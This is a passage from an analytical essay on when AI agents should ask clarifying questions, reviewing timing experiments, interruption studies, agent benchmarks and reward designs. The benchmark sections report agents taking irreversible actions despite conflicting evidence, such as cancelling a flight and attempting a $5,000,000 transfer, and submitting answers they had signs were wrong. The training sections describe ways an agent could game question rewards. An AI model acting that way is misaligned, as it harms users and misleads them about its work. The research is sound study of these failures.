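Suppose the quarterly report takes 40 actions. The agent opens the sales figures, the template and the mailing list in the first 8, builds the tables in the next 30, and writes and sends the email in the last 2. With the earlier figures of 70% confidence and a report worth 10, a perfect answer adds 3 at the start. It still adds 3 after action 8, because the agent opens the same files under both readings. Halfway through the tables, the agent has taken 15 actions that depend on the quarter, so the answer can add at most $3\times(1-15/40)$, or about 1.9. Once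 the tables are finished, it can add at most 0.75.

This calculation divides by all 40 actions, whereas Gulati and colleagues define commitment as a fraction of the actions taken so far. Their definition cannot be quite right, because if every action depends on the goal, that fraction is 100% after the first action, and the answer would be worthless from then on.

The inequality also holds only if the agent cannot redo finished work. The agent can rebuild the tables, although it cannot recall the email. If rebuilding them takes a few minutes, an answer at action 38 is still worth nearly 3, far above the inequality's limit of 0.75. For this report, the answer's value would stay high until the agent sends the email and then drop to zero.

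The model is more useful for guessing which facts are urgent. Goals and context shape almost everything the agent does, so Gulati and colleagues expected answers about them to lose value quickly. Input facts, such as which database to use, affect fewer steps, and an agent can sometimes find them by exploring its environment. An agent may break a constraint for a long time without noticing, and repairing the work may then take more effort than the answer is worth.

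### Supplying the missing fact on schedule

Gulati and colleagues tested this on 84 of Pu and colleagues' underspecified tasks, which come from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many different tools in short tasks (6–20 actions), TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company (6–49 actions), and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software (1–121 actions). The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added only for MCP-Atlas. All four models are about a year old.

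Each model attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. In one condition it had the full instructions, and in another it never learned the missing fact. In the other five, a message supplied the fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the average number of actions the model needed with full instructions. A typical message began "By the way, I should have mentioned". The agents had no tool for asking, so the results show how much an answer helps at each point, regardless of whether an agent would have asked.

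The table gives pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) as a percentage of the task–model pairs.

| Benchmark and missing fact | Pairs | No answer | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
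| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |
| TheAgentCompany, constraint | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
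| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |

The effect of timing is clearest for goals on MCP-Atlas. An answer at 10%, after the first or second action, was almost as good as full instructions. By 30%, the sixth action at the latest, most of the benefit was gone, and by 70% all of it was. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but did not name a format, and the agents chose JSON, a format for programs. When they learned at 10% that the user wanted CSV, a spreadsheet format, they produced it from the start. When they learned at 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

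For missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, success fell more gently, from 46% to 25%. When a request mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, agents listed the tables and often found the right one themselves. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input answers stay useful until about halfway through a task. That seems generous, since at 30% and 50% the answer raised success by only three percentage points, about one pair in 28. The fall was gentler mainly because input answers helped less to begin with. Relative to its starting size, their benefit shrank about as fast as that of goal answers.

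On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers still helped. When the answer came at 90%, agents succeeded on 71% of the pairs with a missing goal, compared with 46% with no answer. The rates were 75% and 63% for missing inputs, and 68% and 56% for missing constraints. Late answers probably helped because an agent can go back and change code it has already written, just as it can rebuild the tables in the report. However, some of these tasks took only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived after the first action, which makes late answers look better than they are.

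### Are late answers worse than none?

Gulati and colleagues conclude in the body of their paper that earlier clarification is better but that there is no sharp cutoff. In the abstract, they write that delaying any kind of clarification past the middle of a task makes performance worse than never asking, but their results mostly contradict this. Of the 22 figures in the table for answers given 70% or 90% of the way through a task, twelve are higher than the figure for no answer, including all eight on SWE-Bench Pro. Four are equal and six are lower, three of them by just one percentage point. One of the larger drops, for context on MCP-Atlas at 70%, amounts to a single pair out of five.

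A late answer can make an agent's work worse. In one TheAgentCompany task, the agent had to write a budget report with all figures in thousands but did not know this at first. When the instruction arrived halfway through the task, agents tried to rescale the finished report and sometimes introduced rounding and formatting errors. They then scored lower on parts of the task than if they had never received the instruction. An agent that starts again from the original data might avoid these errors, but it would need more actions.

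The samples are too small to settle much. On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about a missing goal appear to work better when given 70% of the way through a task than at 50%, but the difference is only three task-model pairs. When context was missing, agents on that benchmark did better with no answer than with full instructions, which can only be noise. The pairs also share tasks, so 18 pairs provide less evidence than 18 separate tasks would. For TheAgentCompany, the counts add up to 130, although 30 tasks and three models make only 90 pairs, so some pairs seem to be counted more than once. In the paper's significance tests, answers given during a task clearly helped only when they supplied a missing goal or constraint, the agents always failed the task without that information, and the answer came no later than 30% of the way through.

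Elsewhere, low success rates hide the effect of timing. On TheAgentCompany, agents with full instructions succeeded at most 29% of the time, and never on the constraint tasks, so no answer could have helped much at any point. On MCP-Atlas, answers about a missing constraint showed no benefit, since agents succeeded on 12% of the pairs both with full instructions and with no answer. Stricter grading may explain these low scores, because Pu and colleagues had selected MCP-Atlas tasks that their models could solve, and in their runs the ability to ask about a missing constraint raised success by 29 to 45 percentage points.

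Different models tended to do well on the same combinations of task and answer time, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany. Gulati and colleagues infer from this that the best time to ask depends on the task and not the model. But the correlations would also be high if the models all failed the same hard tasks no matter when the answer came, so they are weak evidence about timing.

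### Wasted actions

An agent can recover from a late answer and still have wasted a lot of work. Gulati and colleagues count an action before the answer as wasted if it does not appear in the same model's run with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany, no actions were wasted when the answer came 10% of the way through the task, since the agent has to open a browser and find the right page under any reading of the instructions. When the answer came at 90%, 21.7% of the actions before it were wasted. On MCP-Atlas, the wasted share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. The number of wasted actions grows faster than these percentages, because a later answer also comes after more actions. In a ten-action MCP-Atlas task, about 0.4 actions would be wasted at 10% and nearly five at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions to 10.4.

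These figures are upper limits on waste. An agent that lists every table in a database learns something, even if an agent with full instructions would have gone straight to the right one. Two runs with identical instructions may also differ, and Gulati and colleagues do not report how much measured waste this variation alone would produce. Still, waste rises with delay on all three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, where a late answer often still allows the agent to complete the task. For work that an agent can redo, wasted effort may be the main drawback of asking late.

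### When the tested models asked

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions, 100 with each of three models, in which agents working on seven TheAgentCompany tasks could ask a simulated user questions. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it, but the agents chose when to ask.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question |
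|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

If goal answers lose most of their value by 30%, these questions came too late to ask about goals. The paper's curves suggest the timing was reasonable for inputs, although the abstract states that no model asks at the best time. The evidence for the early goal deadline also comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, goal answers made no reliable difference at any point.

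GPT-5.2 completed 3% of its sessions and Claude 11%, although Claude asked later, less often and never more than once. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of their questions. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions. It flagged bad timing in at most 4% of the runs that contained a question, and found far more runs in which agents asked too little or missed the crucial fact.

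### The cost to the person

The best moment for the agent may be a bad one for the manager. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, interrupted 16 students who were correcting a document, summarising a video or searching the web. Each interruption was a full-screen news item with a quiz question, and it came between steps, in the middle of a step or at a random moment. Another group had earlier watched recordings of these tasks and marked where each step ended.

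Students reported 56% more annoyance, 49% more frustration and 55% more time pressure when they were interrupted mid-step rather than between steps. They also found the interruptions between steps more respectful. The timing of the interruption had no significant effect on how long they took to finish the task or to return to it, although the researchers measured the return only to the nearest second.

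In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly students, to answer a manager's emails while a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Excluding time spent on the interruptions, interrupted people finished in 20.3 to 20.6 minutes, compared with 22.8 for people left alone. They made no more errors, though they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Whether the questions were about the task or about something unrelated, such as hot dogs for the company party, made no difference to their speed.

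Gulati and colleagues cite this experiment as measuring the harm from badly timed interruptions, but it varied the topic of the interruptions, not their timing. Both experiments suggest that someone who measures only the manager's output could miss most of the burden of an agent's questions. A few minutes of extra stress may not matter much, but neither experiment shows the effects of months of it.

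A more recent field study agrees with Adamczyk and Bailey's. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an AI assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions. The programmers engaged with 52% of those that appeared just after they had saved a finished set of changes. They dismissed 62% of those that appeared mid-task, after they had rejected an edit by the AI. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work may not want more of it at any time, so timing is only part of the explanation. A suggestion is also easier to ignore than a question that is delaying one's own report.

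For the quarterly report, an answer is probably most useful in the first minute or two, because the manager has just written the request and is still thinking about it, and the agent has not built anything yet. By the middle of the task, the manager has probably moved on to something else.

### Asking first or asking as gaps appear

An agent could ask all its questions at the start. If each interruption reduces the value of the outcome by 1 and each question reduces it by a further 0.2, three separate questions reduce it by 3.6, while one message with all three reduces it by 1.6. Batching loses its advantage if the agent would have found two of the answers in the files, because it would then have asked only one question, which reduces the value by 1.2.

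*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) compared asking questions only before coding with asking them throughout, using 100 software projects adapted from real freelance jobs. In the first arrangement, the agent inspected the files, questioned a simulated client until the agent was satisfied, and then wrote the software without further help. In the second, it could switch between asking and coding at any time. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the projects when it asked first and 26% when it could ask throughout. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%.

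This is surprising, because an agent that can ask at any time can also ask everything at the start. The agents that asked throughout also gave worse answers when tested on what the client wanted. Li and colleagues suggest that these agents confused old assumptions with new requirements as the conversation and the code changed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a similar weakness in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which became much less reliable when users spread their instructions over two or more messages. Having to ask all their questions first may also have made the other agents more thorough. Luna and Flash were the cheapest of the nine models in the benchmark, and stronger models may handle late changes better.

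In the successful approach, Li and colleagues told the agents to look at the existing files, ask about one decision at a time, group only closely related questions and use each answer to choose the next question, rather than send a long questionnaire. This takes several exchanges, which is fine for a simulated client but may irritate a real one. Pu and colleagues' automated judge often marked agents down for putting several questions in one message, but it flagged badly worded or bundled questions only slightly more often in failed runs than in all runs. Bundling may therefore do little harm, and a busy manager might prefer it.

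An agent cannot learn everything it needs by asking questions before it starts work. In the real freelance conversations behind the projects, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came up later. The nine models stopped asking when the client had fully explained, on average, only 34–54% of the hidden requirements. Other gaps appear only during the work, as in the benchmark HiL-Bench. For example, the agent might find two files with different sales figures for October while building the tables.

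The agent could then save the question for a pause in the manager's day and work on August and September in the meantime. If sending the email is the only step left, the agent should stop and wait for the answer, since the answer cannot help once the clients have the wrong figures.

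## How well agents judge when to ask

Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report has two files with different sales figures for October. It has to notice the conflict, realise that none of its files settles it, and ask the manager a question specific enough to get a useful answer. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do all three.

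### Gaps that appear during the work

Researchers at Scale AI took 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, in which an agent answers questions by writing database queries. Annotators added three to five flaws to each task, for a total of 1,131. About 42% are missing facts, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that gives no time limit. Another 36% are ambiguous phrases, such as "early days of the platform", and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern California ones.

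Agents can't see most of the gaps at the start of a task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task and ask questions but could not open the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps. With access to the database, it asked about 61%.

The agent asks its questions through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a list of the task's missing details. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns that exact detail. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question". A broad question gets no answer, and a question about two missing details gets at most one of them. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without the tool and that at least one model usually solved when it had every detail from the start.

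### Ask-F1

A success rate does not show whether an agent asked three good questions or fifty bad ones. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measure precision, the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps that it asks about. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

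In one example, a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each address a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is $2\times0.08\times0.80/0.88$, or 14.5%. A simple average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would reward the agent for asking about everything.

Ask-F1 still doesn't account for the burden of a question or the value of the task. For example, on a task with four gaps, one agent might ask eight questions and fill all four, while another asks two questions and fills two. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the first can finish the task. If finishing is worth 10 points and each question subtracts 1, the first agent scores 2 and the second scores −2. If each question subtracts 2, the second agent scores higher, with −4 to the first agent's −6.

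### Results on HiL-Bench

The table shows the four models that Trinh and colleagues tested first. Success is pass@3, meaning at least one correct solution in three runs.

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
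| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
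| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on database tasks and from 69.1% to 9.4% on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think software is harder because models know many common engineering practices and so assume a plausible default. A database question about "overcrowded" schools has no such default, so models can more easily recognise that information is missing.

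The drop is so steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in 14% of runs. It would do so at least once in three runs 36% of the time, close to its actual score of 39.3%. The same calculation for software tasks gives about 4%, compared with an actual score of 9.4%. Even an agent with a 90% chance of asking about each gap would miss at least one in about a third of runs with four gaps. A request with a single gap, like the one for the third-quarter report, should cause a much smaller drop.

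### Not noticing, not acting, and asking vaguely

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 3,600 records of failed runs. The two GPT models failed mostly because they did not detect the gaps. They asked fewer than two questions per task, although the average task had nearly four gaps. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, it was told that a database column did not exist but wrote a query that used it anyway. The tool hardly changed how these models failed, because they did not ask about gaps they had not detected.

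There is thin evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a problem and carried on more often than other models did. *HiL-Bench*, a summary on Scale's blog by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. But that figure comes from 20 database runs in which Claude had no tool for asking questions, so it could not have asked about its doubts. In runs with the tool, Claude submitted an answer despite clear signs that it was wrong in 8 of 20 such failures (40%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 (31%) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models may therefore differ less in this respect than the summary suggests.

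Gemini's main problem on database tasks was vague questions. It asked more questions than any other model, but only about a third targeted missing information. This may be partly because HiL-Bench's tool for answering questions is strict. If an agent asked whether anything was odd about the October figures, a real manager might well mention the two files, but the tool could reject the question as too broad.

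### Newer models

These results date from spring 2026, and newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0%. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be pass@3 on both kinds of task together. The top score is about twice Opus 4.6's 38.3%. Opus 4.6 has only 24% in the paper, so Scale has probably changed something about the test, and the leaderboard scores are not comparable with the paper's.

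Progress was uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, lower than the older GPT-5.5's 39.7%. The success rates do not measure how many questions the new leaders needed. Some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of test, because 200 of the 300 tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues showed that developers can train a model to do better on them. Still, their conclusion that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full-information performance is out of date.

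### Asking too much and too little

Every HiL-Bench task requires questions, so the benchmark cannot measure whether agents also ask when they don't need to. The tests by Pu and colleagues include some gaps that agents can fill themselves, and the models tested, from late 2025, differed widely in how often they asked. On the short tool-use tasks of MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 questioned the simulated user in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised pass@3 by 32 percentage points for both, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Sonnet about 0.8, so GPT-5.2's extra questions seem to have helped it little.

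GPT-5.2's frequent questions helped it on software repairs. It asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and stayed at 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A model that asks too much on one kind of work may therefore ask about the right amount on another.

A sentence in the instructions can change how much an agent asks. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting for questions or that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed over minor details. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. The answers raised its average progress through the tasks by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so it kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. It presumably dropped the less useful questions first, roughly as it would under a value-of-information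 rule when questions burden the user more.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools and manages its context. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses. Across 20,160 runs, the rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. An agent that rarely asks may therefore need a different harness rather than a different model.

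#### Details the agent could find itself

A question is also unnecessary if the agent already has the answer. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a simulated iPhone with a record of 3,051 past events in the user's life. When the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record shows which restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of people. Each missing detail in the 130 tasks is either in the record or known only to the user.

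All seven models asked for too few of the details that only the user knew. Claude Opus 5 did best, asking for 44% of them, while the others asked for 11–26%. Each model also wasted 23–40% of its requests on repeats, irrelevant questions, or things in the record. Adding a separate phase for questions led agents to ask for more of the missing details and succeed more often, but a larger share of their requests were wasted.

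#### Questions about what the user has already said

The newest models show a similar pattern when requests are less tidy. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks. A language model playing one of 44 invented people rewrote each instruction as that person might put it, leaving out some requirements and sometimes adding others. The agent saw only the rewritten version and could ask up to five questions.

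On information tasks, such as comparing products on live websites, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Astra asked almost as often (21.1%) when it received the complete original instructions, so its higher rate does not mean that it was good at spotting omissions. This comparison is rough because it includes only 38 complete instructions of this type.

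The nine models asked 609 questions in total. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and 23% were about neither. Some of the 53% were probably reasonable, because confirming a price before booking counts as a question about a stated requirement even if the user asked for that confirmation. On tasks that involve an action, such as booking a stay, agents asked questions in 78% of the cases where the user wanted to review something first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of those where the user simply told them to act.

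Li and colleagues then required Astra to ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions on average and took 9.5 more steps per task, but its average completion of the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On action tasks with complete instructions, average completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, with five tasks going from success to failure and one from failure to success.

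The simulated user largely caused those five failures. It added constraints not in the instructions, such as a year for which the website had no data, and the agent followed them. In the main experiment, 78% of its answers added details absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. However, better answers would not have recovered most of the lost points. In 60% of the cases where the rewritten request lowered the score, the agent tried and failed to meet a requirement the user had stated. In just 17%, it lost points solely on things the user had never mentioned.

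### Knowing when not to act

Asking matters most when the agent would otherwise take an action it cannot undo. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other contains a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that disagree. On the changed version, the agent passes if it withholds the critical action and either refuses or asks for clarification.

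The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses or asks. An agent that chooses at random scores at most 25%. This makes the pairs a better test of judgement than HiL-Bench, where asking is always necessary. But they do not test the quality of the agent's questions, because any request for clarification passes.

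The 17 models, all older than GPT-6, averaged 45.7%, and the best two were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the safe versions but held back on only 59.1% of the others. Gemini 3 Flash was the most inclined to act, acting correctly on 91.7% of the safe versions and holding back on 43.6% of the others. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Within each model, success on one version of a pair had a slightly negative correlation with success on the other (−0.10 on average), so being good at a task did not help an agent recognise when to hold back.

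In tasks where the problem appears only during the work, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output in 74% of the failures but went ahead anyway. Conflicting evidence, like the two October files, was the hardest category, with an average paired accuracy of 28%. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

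An agent that weighed the stakes would hold back more often when its action would change something than when it only had to provide information. The models in AgentAbstain barely did. When acting was wrong, they refused or asked in 63.0% of cases where the action would have changed something and 62.0% of cases where they only had to provide information.

An agent may also not know that an action is forbidden. Huang and colleagues compared the effects of unclear goals and unclear restrictions. Unclear goals lowered the task completion rate by 57 percentage points. Unclear restrictions lowered it by only 2 points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed all the restrictions by 73 points. An agent with an unclear goal gets stuck and may ask about it, whereas an agent that hasn't been told about a restriction can finish the task without noticing a problem.

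Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would help agents finish much of the work they had left undone but prevent few of the violations, because the agents seldom asked in the runs where they broke a rule. Some violations were unavoidable, since an agent can't be expected to guess every rule it hasn't been told. The manager with the quarterly report would be safer saying "don't email the clients before I've seen it" at the start than expecting the agent to ask.

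### What the tests build in

HiL-Bench's tasks are almost impossible without asking questions, because Trinh and colleagues removed any that models could solve by guessing. Its success rates therefore show how much questions help when an agent has to ask, but are weak evidence of how much they help with ordinary requests, many of which are complete or have gaps that the agent can fill. In iPrefBench, 41.5% of the tasks contain nothing that only the user knows, and Pu and colleagues also include gaps that agents reliably fill themselves. Agents failed to ask many necessary questions on these more mixed tests as well, so that finding does not depend on HiL-Bench's choice of tasks.

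The user in these benchmarks is also always available and never minds another question, and Scale Labs tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is there to help. If agents miss decisive gaps under these conditions, the cause cannot be reluctance to bother a real person. The same conditions make it harder to tell which agents ask too much. GPT-5.2's 1.7 questions per run might be fine for someone watching the agent work but irritating for someone in a meeting, and its precision would be the same in both cases.

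HiL-Bench's tool gives the correct answer whenever it recognises a question. It rejects some good questions, about 9% in a check against human judgements, but an agent can rephrase them and try again. Because the answers are so dependable, asking more relevant questions should raise an agent's success rate. PersonaCUABench's simulated user was less dependable, and requiring agents to ask a question did not help there. The gains on HiL-Bench are therefore probably close to the most an agent could get from asking a real person. If a task has four gaps and each answer is right 90% of the time, an agent that asks about all four gets every detail right in only 66% of runs.

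## Training agents to ask and to remember answers

An agent may guess because its training rewarded guessing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the result, an agent that correctly guesses "fiscal" gets the same score as one that asked the manager. Trinh and colleagues argue that current benchmarks encourage guessing in this way.

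But guesses are often wrong, so this can't be the whole explanation. If a correct report earns a reward of 1, an agent that is 70% sure of the quarter earns 0.7 on average by guessing and 1 by asking a reliable manager. Training on success alone should then teach it to ask. If nobody is there to answer, the agent learns to guess, because stopping earns 0. When the instructions are complete, as in the benchmarks that Trinh and colleagues criticise, asking gains nothing, and the model never learns when a question would help. And if questions carry no penalty, an agent may learn to ask far too many.

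### HiL-Bench's training experiment

Trinh and colleagues tried rewarding the questions themselves. They trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), once on HiL-Bench's database tasks and once on its software tasks. Each time, they used 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a new gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned the share of the gaps it had found. With $g$ of $G$ gaps found and $w$ wasted questions, the total is

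$$R = 0.3g - 0.1w + \frac{g}{G}.$$

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks about all four and also asks one unnecessary question earns $1.2 - 0.1 + 1 = 2.1$. An agent that asks nothing earns 0, even if it guesses all four details correctly and completes the task. The reward doesn't depend on completing the task, so the first agent would still earn 2.1 if it ignored the answers and submitted a broken query.

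The reward also penalizes wasted questions only lightly. In this example, a useful question adds 0.55 and a wasted one subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. An agent could ask 20 useless questions along with the four useful ones and still earn 0.2, more than for asking nothing.

The table shows the results from Elfeki and colleagues' chart. The two figures for training on the other kind of task are a best reading, because their labels are hard to match to the chart's points.

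| Test tasks | Ask-F1 before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind | Pass@3 before training | Pass@3, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | about 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | about 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Ask-F1, which combines the precision and recall of the agent's questions, rose a lot on both kinds of task. The agent also completed about four more of the 30 database test tasks and about two more of the 30 software test tasks, although the reward did not include task success.

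Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer between databases and software that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it cannot work out. A simpler explanation is that it learned to ask a few specific questions every time. That would also improve its results on both kinds of task, because they have the same tool for asking, contain three to five gaps each, and can't be completed without questions. Because every task requires questions, the results also can't show whether the model learned when *not* to ask.

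Other recent methods try to teach agents both when to ask and when not to. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) separately rewards asking at the right time and asking a question that recovers the missing fact. *CLEAT* (2026) tests its trained agent on both vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask for 83.95% of the whole set.

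### Scoring a reply by what follows

A question contributes nothing to the task at the moment an agent asks it, so a reward for the immediate reply favours answering. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each reply by the conversation that it leads to. After a candidate reply, the model and a simulated user continue for a few turns, and the program scores the whole conversation. The reward for a reply $m$, given the conversation so far $h$ and the user's goal $g$, is the average score over possible continuations $f$:

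$$\text{MR}(m\mid h,g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f\mid g)\big].$$

The score $R^*$ adds task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. In one example, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply immediately gave code that also deleted common words, which the user did not want. Another first asked what the user needed. A language model that judged only helpfulness rated the immediate code higher, but the forward-looking reward was much higher for the question.

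Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The tasks came from 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 maths problems. They compared the trained model with the same model given only instructions to ask questions. One trained version raised the pass rate in coding from 11.0% to 13.0% and accuracy in maths from 12.5% to 16.5%. The documents it helped write were slightly more similar to the target articles. The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is relative to these low scores, and the gains in coding and maths are only two and four percentage points.

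The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Real people took part in the final test, though not in the training. Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the original model, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is decent evidence that the training helped real users, but CollabLLM was a writing assistant in a chat window, not an agent with tools. Participants also had to exchange at least eight messages with it, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who want to hand over a task and leave.

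### Putting a price on the user's effort

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds the user's effort and preferences to the reward. The agents looked for the code responsible for a software fault, or researched questions using a fixed collection of web pages. A language model shortened each request, from an average of 194 words to 11 in the software tasks, and GPT-5 Nano played a user who had the original request.

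The reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Task success:** up to 1 for the right answer.
- **Effort:** a bonus of 0.05 if every question is easy, meaning that the user can answer it from the original request. A question the user cannot answer subtracts 0.1, and one that would require the user to do research subtracts 0.5.
- **Preferences:** a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preferred style, such as one question at a time or multiple choice, and a penalty for ignoring it.

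The penalties matter more than the bonuses because training caps the total reward at 1. A fully correct answer earns 1 whether the agent asked an easy question or guessed. After a hard question, a correct answer earns only about 0.5, so an agent with a better than even chance of guessing right earns more on average by guessing. If the manager had to call the finance department to find out which quarter to use, an agent that was 70% sure would learn not to ask. That would be reasonable for a draft but not for an email to clients, and the agent would learn it for both because the reward is the same whether a mistake is damaging or harmless.

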